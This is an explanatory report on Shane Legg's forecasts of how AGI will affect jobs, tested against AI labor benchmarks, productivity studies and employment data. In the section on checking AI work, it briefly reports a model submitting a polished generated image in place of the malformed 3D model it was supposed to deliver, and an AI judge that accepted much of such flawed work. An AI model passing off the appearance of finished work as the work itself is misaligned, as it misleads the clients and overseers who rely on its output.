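# Shane Legg's forecasts of how AGI will change work and the economy, 2023–2025

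## Who Shane Legg is and what he means by AGI

Shane Legg is a New Zealand computer scientist and a co-founder of DeepMind, the British artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, according to the biography in Edge's *Shane Legg*. He is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, and Legg has been publishing dates for its arrival since 2009. In interviews from 2023 to 2025, he also forecast how advanced AI would affect work and the economy. Those forecasts depend on his dates and on his definition of AGI, which is narrower than most people's.

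In his 2008 doctoral thesis, Legg tried to define intelligence mathematically. He defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Each environment has the weight 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about this work in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg named two defects. Nobody can compute K in general, and K depends on which computer the program is written for, a free choice that changes the weights and therefore the scores. His solution was to anchor the measure to human intelligence in a human sort of environment, because people already understand human intelligence and know it to be powerful.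 His current definition of AGI uses the same human reference point without the mathematics.

Legg also helped name AGI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized "artificial general intelligence" in 2007 at Legg's suggestion, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* Legg described this to the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025; the transcript is in StationLM's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Goertzel wanted a title for a book about the old dream of thinking machines, as opposed to programs that only play poker, and Legg proposed adding the word "general". (They learned years later that Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security.) Legg meant the term to name a field of study, but people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, treating it as a kind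 of machine. That use required a definition, and Legg conceded to Fry that perhaps he should have supplied one at the time.

Legg now works mostly on what happens after AGI arrives. If AGI arrives and is reasonably safe, he asked Fry, what about everything else? His questions range from machine consciousness to the distribution of wealth. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company opened the institute in September 2026 as a platform for essays on such questions. Legg is its managing editor and a director alongside Demis Hassabis and James Manyika.

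### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He argues that a machine meeting a lower bar would still fail at things we would expect of an ordinary person, while a much higher bar would exclude many people, even though people are the model of general intelligence. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing a new theory in physics and composing a great symphony. He separates the two because a machine could match typical performance while its makers still had no idea how to produce the exceptional kind. The level beyond full AGI is artificial superintelligence, by which he loosely means a system as general as an AGI and far more capable than any human, though he says every definition he has tried has had some significant problem.

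Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. Testers first assemble a battery of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands of them, for which they know how people typically perform. The AI must reach that level on every task. If it passes, a team of people spends a month or two, perhaps longer, looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. The team may look inside the system and use any method it likes. A single such task would show that the system is not AGI. If the team finds none, Legg would accept the system as AGI for practical purposes. He described much the same procedure to Patel in 2023, and said the second stage is needed because no battery can contain everything that people can do.

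The weak point in Legg's definition is the word "typically". He does not say what share of the population must be able to do a task before it counts, and he leaves the team hunting for failures to judge what people can typically do. Two honest teams could disagree about whether misreading a complicated diagram counts as a failure by the machine or is a mistake people commonly make. Legg also did not tell Fry who should run the test. Until someone runs it, any judgement about whether AGI has arrived, including Legg's, is a matter of opinion.

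In December 2025 he thought existing systems were well short of AGI, though their abilities were uneven. They could use some 150 languages and provide information about the suburb of a small New Zealand town where he grew up. They were unreliable at judging which of two cars in a picture was actually bigger, or counting how many lines met at a point in a diagram. The gap that matters most for employment was continual learning. A new employee has to learn the job over weeks and months, and the models of the time were poor at that.

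This test is all or nothing. An AI could take over much paid work and still not count as AGI for Legg because it failed at some ordinary task that no employer pays for. He also told Fry that reaching minimal AGI need not revolutionize the world, since the typical person is no Mozart or Einstein. He was less cautious two years earlier, when he told Patel that human-level intelligence would be economically transformative because machines could then do the cognitive tasks that people do in the economy. The earlier remark seems closer to the truth if the machine is also cheap, because a system with merely typical abilities that anyone could copy a million times would have a large effect on the economy.

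Legg resists defining AGI by its economic effects, as other people do. When Fry raised the proposal that an AGI should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million, he answered that many people would struggle to do it, while a trading program might manage it but be able to do nothing else. The disagreement became public in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, agreed. Legg told the Financial Times that this was premature, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the interview. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own standard, which is the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive labor. His own institute has meanwhile made the terminology a little less clear. Its launch essay, as Constantin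 reports, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal one.

### His odds, and how they have moved

Legg told Patel that he formed his view of when AGI would arrive around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book persuaded him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms able to exploit it increasingly valuable, so people would find them, and that better algorithms would in turn attract more investment in computing and data. He expected that some time in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

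By 2011 he had put numbers on this in a blog post that Patel read back to him. He gave a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates) with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. Measured from 2011, such a curve has its halfway point near 2027, which gives slightly better than even odds by 2028. In October 2023 he told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In December 2025 he gave Fry the same figure and specified that he meant minimal AGI, with full AGI to follow three to six years later and in any case within a decade. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports the same numbers. In September 2026 he denied that AGI had arrived but still gave the 50% figure.

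A forecaster who repeats the same odds for the same deadline as it gets closer has become more optimistic, though Fry was right in one sense to praise Legg's consistency. The deadline appears to be the end of 2028, which fits his joke to Patel that in 2029 somebody would tell him he had been wrong. If the chance is spread evenly over the time remaining, 50% in October 2023 meant that AGI had about a one in eight chance of arriving in any given year. By September 2026, the same 50% meant about one in four. On November 25, 2026, he raised his estimate to about 65% for minimal AGI "before 2028". Read literally, that phrase also brings the deadline forward to the end of 2027, thirteen months away, which makes the revision much larger than fifteen percentage points.

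No single outcome can refute a forecast of 50%, as Legg pointed out to Patel. In his favour, he settled on roughly these dates before the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012, when few people took the subject seriously, and the dates no longer look eccentric. But his argument concerns computing, data and algorithms, and does not address employers, wages or how quickly firms change the way they work. A good record on AI progress therefore adds only a little to the credibility of his forecasts about jobs.

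### The interviews

Three conversations contain most of what Legg said on the subject in these years. His interview with Dwarkesh Patel, dated 26 October 2023 in the Dwarkesh Podcast listing for *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), has a clean published transcript and is the best source for his reasoning about when AGI might arrive, but it contains little about the economy. When Patel asked whether the years to 2028 would bring trillions of dollars of economic impact and a world gone crazy, Legg replied that he mostly expected more factual models and a great many useful applications.

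In the same month, Legg took part in a conversation at a TED conference on AI, published as *The transformative potential of AGI* (Legg and Anderson, 2023). TED's description mentions what the world might look like once AGI arrives and how to build it safely, but not jobs or the economy. None of the forecasts examined here comes from that conversation.

The main source is the Fry podcast of 11 December 2025, which contains all three of Legg's forecasts about work. StationLM's transcript of it is machine-made and gets some names wrong (Hassabis appears as "Asabis" and Gubrud as "Brudd"), so it is a good guide to what Legg meant but a less certain one to his exact words. Press accounts match it on the main points. Storyboard18's *Google DeepMind co-founder outlines laptop rule* includes his remark about laptop work, with the qualification "to some extent", and The Daily Star's *AI will eliminate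 remote jobs* includes his figures for software engineers. The Daily Star's headline, however, goes well beyond the transcript, where Legg says that advanced AI will be able to operate in such work but does not say that the jobs will vanish. Much of the public argument about his views has been about the headline's claim.

Google DeepMind commissioned the podcast, according to the credits reproduced in Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, and Google sells AI to the employers whose staffing Legg was discussing. Google benefits if customers believe that its tools will soon do valuable work and if governments believe that the next few years will be calm, and Legg's forecasts support both beliefs. This does not make them wrong, and he held his views on timing well before Google bought DeepMind. His refusal to announce AGI in 2026 is weak evidence of independence, because the announcement he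 declined to endorse was a competitor's.

### Which forecasts labor data can test

Legg made three testable forecasts about work. He said that work a person can do entirely through a laptop is the most exposed to advanced AI. He also said that within a few years, software work that used to need 100 engineers may need about 20. Finally, he predicted that the next few years would bring uneven change, with disruption in some parts of the labor market but not the massive economic disruption that Fry had asked him about.

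Legg also told Fry about a later period, when the arrangement by which people offer their labor in return for a share of what the economy produces "may not work the same anymore". He had told the heads of leading British universities that AGI would be here in ten years and would begin to do a significant fraction of all kinds of cognitive labor. These claims are conditional on AGI, which by his own definition does not exist yet, so labor statistics cannot yet test them. Low unemployment in 2026 is not evidence against them, and a wave of layoffs that year would not be evidence for them, though one can still argue with his reasons.

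Legg's forecasts about engineers and the pace of change can be partly tested, because he attached them to "the next few years", counting from December 2025, and one of those years has passed. But he named no statistic or end date, so if a year's evidence goes against them, a defender can always say they need more time. The laptop forecast is harder to test because "advanced AI" has no date and "to some extent" is easily satisfied, but researchers can give today's systems this kind of work and count how much of it they finish.

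Legg's own dates make the line between the two periods less clear. When he told Fry not to expect massive disruption in the next few years, he also guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, and he has since become more confident that it is near. His forecast of no massive disruption may therefore have to hold even after minimal AGI arrives. Both views are consistent only if minimal AGI changes the economy little at first, which is what he told Fry but is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel.

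## Why work done on a laptop comes first

Near the end of the podcast, Fry asked Legg whether any industries would escape the effects of AI. His answer included a rule of thumb that the press calls the laptop rule. If a person could do all of a job remotely, over the internet, using a laptop's normal keyboard, screen, camera, speaker and microphone, the job is probably "very much cognitive work", and Legg thinks that "advanced AI will be able to operate in that space to some extent", according to StationLM's transcript. He ruled out exotic equipment, such as a full-body haptic suit for controlling a robot.

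Legg expected physical work to be relatively safe. Even if AI gets better at thinking quite quickly, he doubted that robots would be able to do a plumber's job in the short to medium term. Once they could, he expected them to take a good while longer to become cheaper than a plumber. He also made an exception for work that people value because a particular person does it. An influencer may need only a laptop, but followers know a real person is behind the posts, and Legg said this may be valuable in many cases.

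Legg's forecast includes difficult, well-paid work. He remarked that much of the very highly paid work today is elite cognitive work. His examples were lawyers handling complex international mergers, people doing advanced finance, and machine learning and software engineers. All of them could do most of their work on a laptop.

### What the press made of it

News coverage in the last week of December 2025 dropped Legg's hedge "to some extent". *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Warns AI May Eliminate Remote Jobs*, an OECD page in a database of AI incidents, lists ten articles about the interview. Eight have headlines about AI ending, killing or replacing remote work, and India Today's adds that work from home will no longer exist. These headlines misread Legg's rule, which uses remote work as a test of what equipment a job needs. Where the worker sits makes no difference, so an accountant who spends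 all day at a computer in the office is as exposed as one who does the same work at home.

Some of the coverage also attributes words to Legg that he may not have said. Business Today's *End of work-from-home?* (2025) quotes him as saying that a job someone can do remotely with just a computer is "potentially at risk", and that purely cognitive remote jobs are "particularly vulnerable". Neither phrase is in StationLM's transcript of the 48-minute audio. The video is longer, with its last part starting at 50 minutes according to Video Highlight's timecodes, so Legg may have used the phrases in a passage missing from the audio. The second quotation begins with "obs" instead of "jobs", which suggests careless copying. Storyboard18 was more careful, but it added a mouse to the equipment Legg listed and credited him with the name "laptop rule", which is not in the transcript either.

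### Why software moves faster than robots

If a job passes Legg's test, all its inputs and outputs are already digital, so an AI system can receive the same emails, files and video calls as the worker and send back the same kinds of work, without anyone having to redesign a building or invent a mechanical hand. Software is also cheap to copy. A company with one AI system that can check contracts can run a thousand copies by renting more computers, but a company with one robot plumber would have to build 999 more.

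AI has also become cheaper much faster than robots have. Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, report in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. At that pace, it falls fivefold in about 14 months. The inflation-adjusted price of the average industrial robot took 30 years to fall that far, from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. Employers therefore have a rapidly growing incentive to replace people in cognitive work and a much weaker one elsewhere.

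Kording and Marinescu built an economic model around this difference. They divide production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which contains whatever people can do virtually. Their line is close to Legg's, because they count surgery and live courtroom advocacy as physical despite the thought involved. Total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, τ is the weight on physical output, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. In their baseline ρ is negative, which makes the two complements: a better recipe is of limited use without a cook. As I grows without limit, I^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P, a ceiling that depends only on physical output. Suppose, with round numbers chosen for illustration, that τ is one half, ρ is −1 and P is 1. Raising I from 1 to 10 then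 raises total output from 1 to about 1.8, and even infinite intelligence would raise it only to 2. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

In the model, AI performs a rising share of intelligence tasks, and displaced workers either crowd into the intelligence tasks that remain or move to physical work. Cheaper intelligence pushes wages up by raising total output, but wages also face downward pressure as workers crowd into fewer kinds of work. In the baseline simulation, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall. A period of rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that workers are safe.

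But the later fall in wages depends on the model's assumptions. When Kording and Marinescu let the stock of AI double every six months, wages rose the whole time AI was replacing workers in the intelligence sector, and levelled off some time after it had replaced them all. A firmer result is that automation cannot lower wages in the model unless the intelligence sector's share of employment shrinks, a change statisticians could look for. The model also assumes that workers move freely between the sectors and earn the same wage in both. A merger lawyer who had to become a plumber would spend years retraining and probably take a large pay cut, so the model leaves out much of the harm to the well-paid people Legg was talking about.

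### Four jobs, and how many others like them

Merger lawyers are the clearest case because they work with contracts and company records and negotiate by video call, all on a laptop. Researchers have begun to test AI on this kind of work. Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark consists of tasks in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting that take an expert about two hours, such as deciding whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best score was 30% in February 2026. Trial lawyers are more protected, at least for the hours they spend in court, so the rule can apply differently within a single profession.

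The plumber falls outside the rule, but may be less secure than Legg suggested. Kaufman (2026) argues in *Teleoperated Humans* that AI will soon change physical work, even without robots, by telling people what to do. Satellite navigation already does this for drivers, planning the route while the person handles the car. An AI could similarly look at a leak through a phone's camera and direct a less experienced worker to the right valve. Someone would still have to do the work by hand, but plumbers are also paid for their years of training, which would be worth less.

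The influencer passes the equipment test, so only Legg's second exception protects them. That exception covers the person whose name is on the channel, but not a video editor or scriptwriter the audience has never heard of. Far more people do that sort of work than become famous.

A schoolteacher is harder to place. Kording and Marinescu classify classroom teaching as physical because pupils benefit from having a teacher in the room. Many teachers worked through laptops during the pandemic, but Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that American school districts with virtual learning did significantly worse. Writing lesson materials and marking essays are still laptop work, and they take up a good part of a teacher's week. Legg's test applies only to whole jobs, so teaching fails it, and the test doesn't cover what happens to a job when much of the work in it would pass.

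*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, is the usual starting point for a rough estimate of how many jobs the rule covers. They estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of all wages. This implies that these jobs paid about 45% more on average than the rest, which supports Legg's remark about high pay. Dingel and Neiman used surveys of what each occupation involves. They excluded occupations that tie people to a place, such as those that involve daily outdoor work or operating vehicles, and counted the rest as possible from home.

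Their measure counts jobs that can be done from home, including jobs that take more than a laptop, so it is broader than Legg's rule. They counted nearly all teaching jobs, for instance, without considering how well the work would go. They were also studying the pandemic, not what AI can do. Kording and Marinescu use a higher figure from other researchers, that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic. The laptop rule probably covers about a third of American jobs, and certainly not all of the 60%.

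### How much remote work AI can finish

The most direct test of the rule is to give AI systems real remote work and see whether the results are good enough to sell. Scale Labs, the research arm of the company Scale AI, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the Remote Labor Index to do this. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they gathered 550 projects that freelancers had completed on the online marketplace Upwork and kept 240, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with averages of 28.9 hours and about $630.

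The AI receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system, Manus, scored 2.5%. Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish quality, and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as a truncated video.

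The rate has since risen quickly. In February 2026 the best was about 4%. By July, when the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered new results from the index's makers, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, according to Anthropic's comparisons, reproduced in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The best rate doubled about four times in 13 months. It cannot double twice more without passing 100%, but a system that can finish two in five of these projects to a professional standard is well beyond "to some extent" for some kinds of freelance work.

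Some of the early improvement came from giving the AI more time, a larger budget and outside criticism. The first systems had an hour and $30 per project. By July the limits were 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI criticized each draft before submission. The source of the improvement matters less to an employer than to a scientist, because the employer can buy the same setup, but the employer does have to consider its cost. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. At the November success rate, the same spending would come to about $360 per success, which is below the average freelance price but above the median. These figures are upper limits because most attempts stayed under the cap, but they exclude the cost of finding which results are good.

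AI systems do far better on smaller pieces of work. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. A typical task is preparing a price quotation for a customer in a spreadsheet, and the average task takes a person about seven hours. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional 74% of the time, as Brand and Burnham report, while the best rate on the Remote Labor Index was still 4%. Length does not explain the whole gap, because the benchmarks also test different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks mostly involve text and office documents, which language models handle well, while the Remote Labor Index leans heavily toward video, images and 3D models. Within the index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes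 some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly.

So the index probably understates what AI can do in laptop jobs that are mainly writing and analysis. It also omits remote work that involves dealing with other people, such as customer service and tutoring, because its makers excluded any project that needed direct contact with the client. Passing either test shows that AI can produce the work a person hands over, but a job usually involves more than that.

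Upwork's market offers a different kind of evidence, because clients there can stop hiring people as soon as AI is good enough. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork published on November 10, 2026, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, that clients were asking for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from the message that AI creates work for freelancers. The larger budgets also do not show that freelancers as a group are earning more, because a client who now generates a logo instead of buying one posts no project. The study came out the day after Fable 5.2, so it cannot reflect what clients will do with a system that completes 41% of such projects.

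### What a finished project leaves out

Critics of predictions like Legg's argue that outsiders underestimate what other people's jobs involve. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) makes this case, and adds that large volumes of AI output could require more coordination and decision-making. A remote project manager, for example, may produce only emails and schedules, but the job's value lies in knowing things no brief contains, such as which supplier always delivers late and which two colleagues will not work together. Brand and Burnham have a similar reservation about the benchmarks, whose tasks are not tied to any company's policies and strategy. They expect AI systems that score highly to change these jobs more than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

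Checking AI work is a burden because, for now, a competent person has to do it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it until it agreed with them about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the work of a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so an employer who trusted the judge would have paid for a lot of bad work. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed, as anyone who opened the model would have noticed.

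Legg's reply, in effect, is that experts like to believe their own field is deep and special, and that they judge AI by what it could not do a year ago. The Remote Labor Index supports the second point, since anyone who dismissed AI because of its October 2025 results was badly out of date by the following November. His reply also partly answers the argument from unwritten knowledge, because new employees do not know about the late supplier either, and they learn. Legg expects researchers to give AI the same ability to learn on the job. If they do, unwritten knowledge will protect workers less.

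Accountability is different because the need for it does not depend on what AI can do. A company buying a competitor would want a lawyer to answer for the contract even if an AI had drafted every clause perfectly. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and the need for accountability is one reason to agree. But one partner can answer for documents that ten junior lawyers used to draft, so the profession may survive with far fewer jobs.

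## Will 20 software engineers do the work of 100?

Legg put a number on the change for only one occupation, software engineering. According to StationLM's transcript, he told Fry that AI would write a growing share of software over the next few years, and that "where prior you needed 100 software engineers, maybe you need 20". Those 20 would use advanced AI tools.

The forecast is about how many engineers a given amount of work will require. Legg added that AI would make people in such fields more productive, but he did not say how many engineers employers would want in total. Fry mentioned "those 80 software engineers who are no longer needed", along with graduates who were noticing that AI affected them first. Legg did not address either point. The Daily Star wrote that a team of 100 could shrink to 20, which may well happen to a particular team. But an employer could also keep all 100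 and build five times as much software, if there is enough demand for it.

### What the forecast implies for jobs

Twenty engineers can do the work of 100 only if each produces five times as much as before. Suppose the price of software then falls to a fifth. How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant, buyers want 5^e times as much software. Each engineer now writes five times as much, so the number of engineers needed is

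N = 100 × 5^e / 5 = 100 × 5^(e−1)

| Elasticity (e) | Software bought, compared with before | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45 |
| 1 | 5 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224 |

Employment therefore falls by 80% only if customers buy the same amount of software when it sells for a fifth of the price. If e is above 1, the same forecast implies that employers will hire more engineers.

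The formula assumes that engineers' wages stay the same, that the AI costs nothing and that sellers pass all their savings on to buyers. The last two assumptions raise its estimate of employment. If AI bills and higher profits took up half the savings, the price would fall by 40% instead of 80%. At an elasticity of 1, buyers would then want about 1.7 times as much software, which 33 engineers could write.

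Legg did not give Fry an elasticity, and the evidence on it is mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites work by Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications in software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use. That suggests a low elasticity for the kind of app people download. But companies also write a lot of software for themselves, and some of that work has been waiting for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so Anthropic would presumably have put up with the errors if it had needed to pay someone to fix them.

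### How much of the code AI writes

Legg's premise, that AI would write a larger fraction of software, has already come true. AI generated just over a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, according to McKenna (2024), *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*. The share reached 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's engineers review this code before accepting it. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

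Both companies sell AI coding tools and have unusually good access to them. The share seems to be lower elsewhere, though surveys use a looser measure. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 979 people estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. All of them already used AI at work, so the average for all developers was probably lower.

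An 80% share does not confirm Legg's forecast. Even if people write only a fifth of the code, a fifth of the engineers may not be enough, because AI may be writing code that engineers would not otherwise have written, and because engineers do more than write code. They also decide what to build, find out why things break and check each other's work, and now they have to check the AI's work as well. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who was supervising an AI coding agent and spotted a physically invalid calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests.

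AI also writes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, some of it useful and some not. GitHub, the website where most of the world's programmers store their work, received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. The number of commits is weak evidence of how much better software has become.

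### How much more engineers get done

The best-known experiment on this question found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. It randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own gains.

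METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

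A fivefold rise in output means doing the same work in 80% less time. The most optimistic end of METR's intervals is 38% less, which would make developers about 1.6 times as productive. Fivefold gains happen on particular tasks, such as the ones that developer held back. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave another example, a complex code migration that took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) warns that such claims are almost impossible to check. Legg's forecast requires gains of that size on average across all of a team's work.

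The best evidence on whole companies comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Their records came from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the activity of engineering teams, and covered 718 firms and about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review) by 23%. But Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in the number of finished tasks, and could rule out an increase larger than 12%. They also found no sign that the tasks had become bigger.

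Much of the extra code was held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers asked for revisions more often. Chen and Stratton's figures average over all of a firm's engineers, including those who rarely use the tools, so a heavy user may gain much more. But Legg's forecast is about how many engineers an employer needs, so the firm's average is the right measure.

The results of other studies conflict, partly because the studies measure different things. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists earlier findings that range from no change in output to 40% more merged pull requests. Wittig and Mailach reviewed the research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five.

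Surveys are also inconclusive. In one that METR (2026) published in May, engineers and researchers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said that AI saved them at least ten hours a week, only a quarter of a normal working week, fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Developers may have forgotten how long tasks used to take, or they may have been spending the time correcting AI output.

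### The view from an AI company

If anyone is close to Legg's ratio, it should be the companies that build the models. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll, the median member of its research teams said they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

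Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, tried to work out what eight times the code is worth. The simplest version of the model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. Total output then rises by

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that used to go on coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.8 times. This result barely changes if extra code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and to about 2 if AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

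By the same formula, code output would have to rise 25-fold for total output to rise fivefold, as Legg's number implies. If code output rose only eightfold, engineers would also have to do all their other work about three times as fast. Having AI write the remaining fifth of Anthropic's code would not achieve this by itself, because people now spend most of their time on work other than writing code.

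Epoch AI, a research group, found signs of the same trend at OpenAI. It asked AI models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex software would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the 41 core contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained changes that would together have taken more than 24 hours, compared with about 1% in the second half of 2025. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

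### Employment so far

American employers have not cut their engineering staff by close to 80%. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology cites a paper by Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but that since ChatGPT appeared it had grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Three years at that rate would leave roughly 9% fewer engineers than without AI. Chen and Stratton could not attribute any significant change in employment to AI at the firms they studied. Their estimate for engineers is imprecise, and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8% after a firm adopts agents.

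Some companies do connect AI with their staffing. Snap, which runs Snapchat, said in 2026 that AI generated 65% of its new code, and it reportedly adjusted its planned headcount immediately. Such announcements are hard to interpret, since a company that wants to save money has a reason to credit AI for the savings. Most employers can also shrink a team without an announcement, by not replacing people who leave. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that firing engineers is expensive and loses the knowledge that helps the rest use AI well, while ordinary turnover can reduce the team by as much within a few years. If Legg is right, people looking for their first job should notice the effect first.

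### The dispute over young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) described this pattern. The researchers used payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States, to compare employment in occupations with high and low AI exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. The version of these data in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* covers 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022, in more than 730 occupations. The researchers divide occupations into five groups by exposure and follow each age group separately.

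In August 2026 they published an update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

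The dashboard shows the same pattern among software developers, with a large fall in employment for those aged 22 to 25, modest falls for the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, and worse at applying what people learn from experience.

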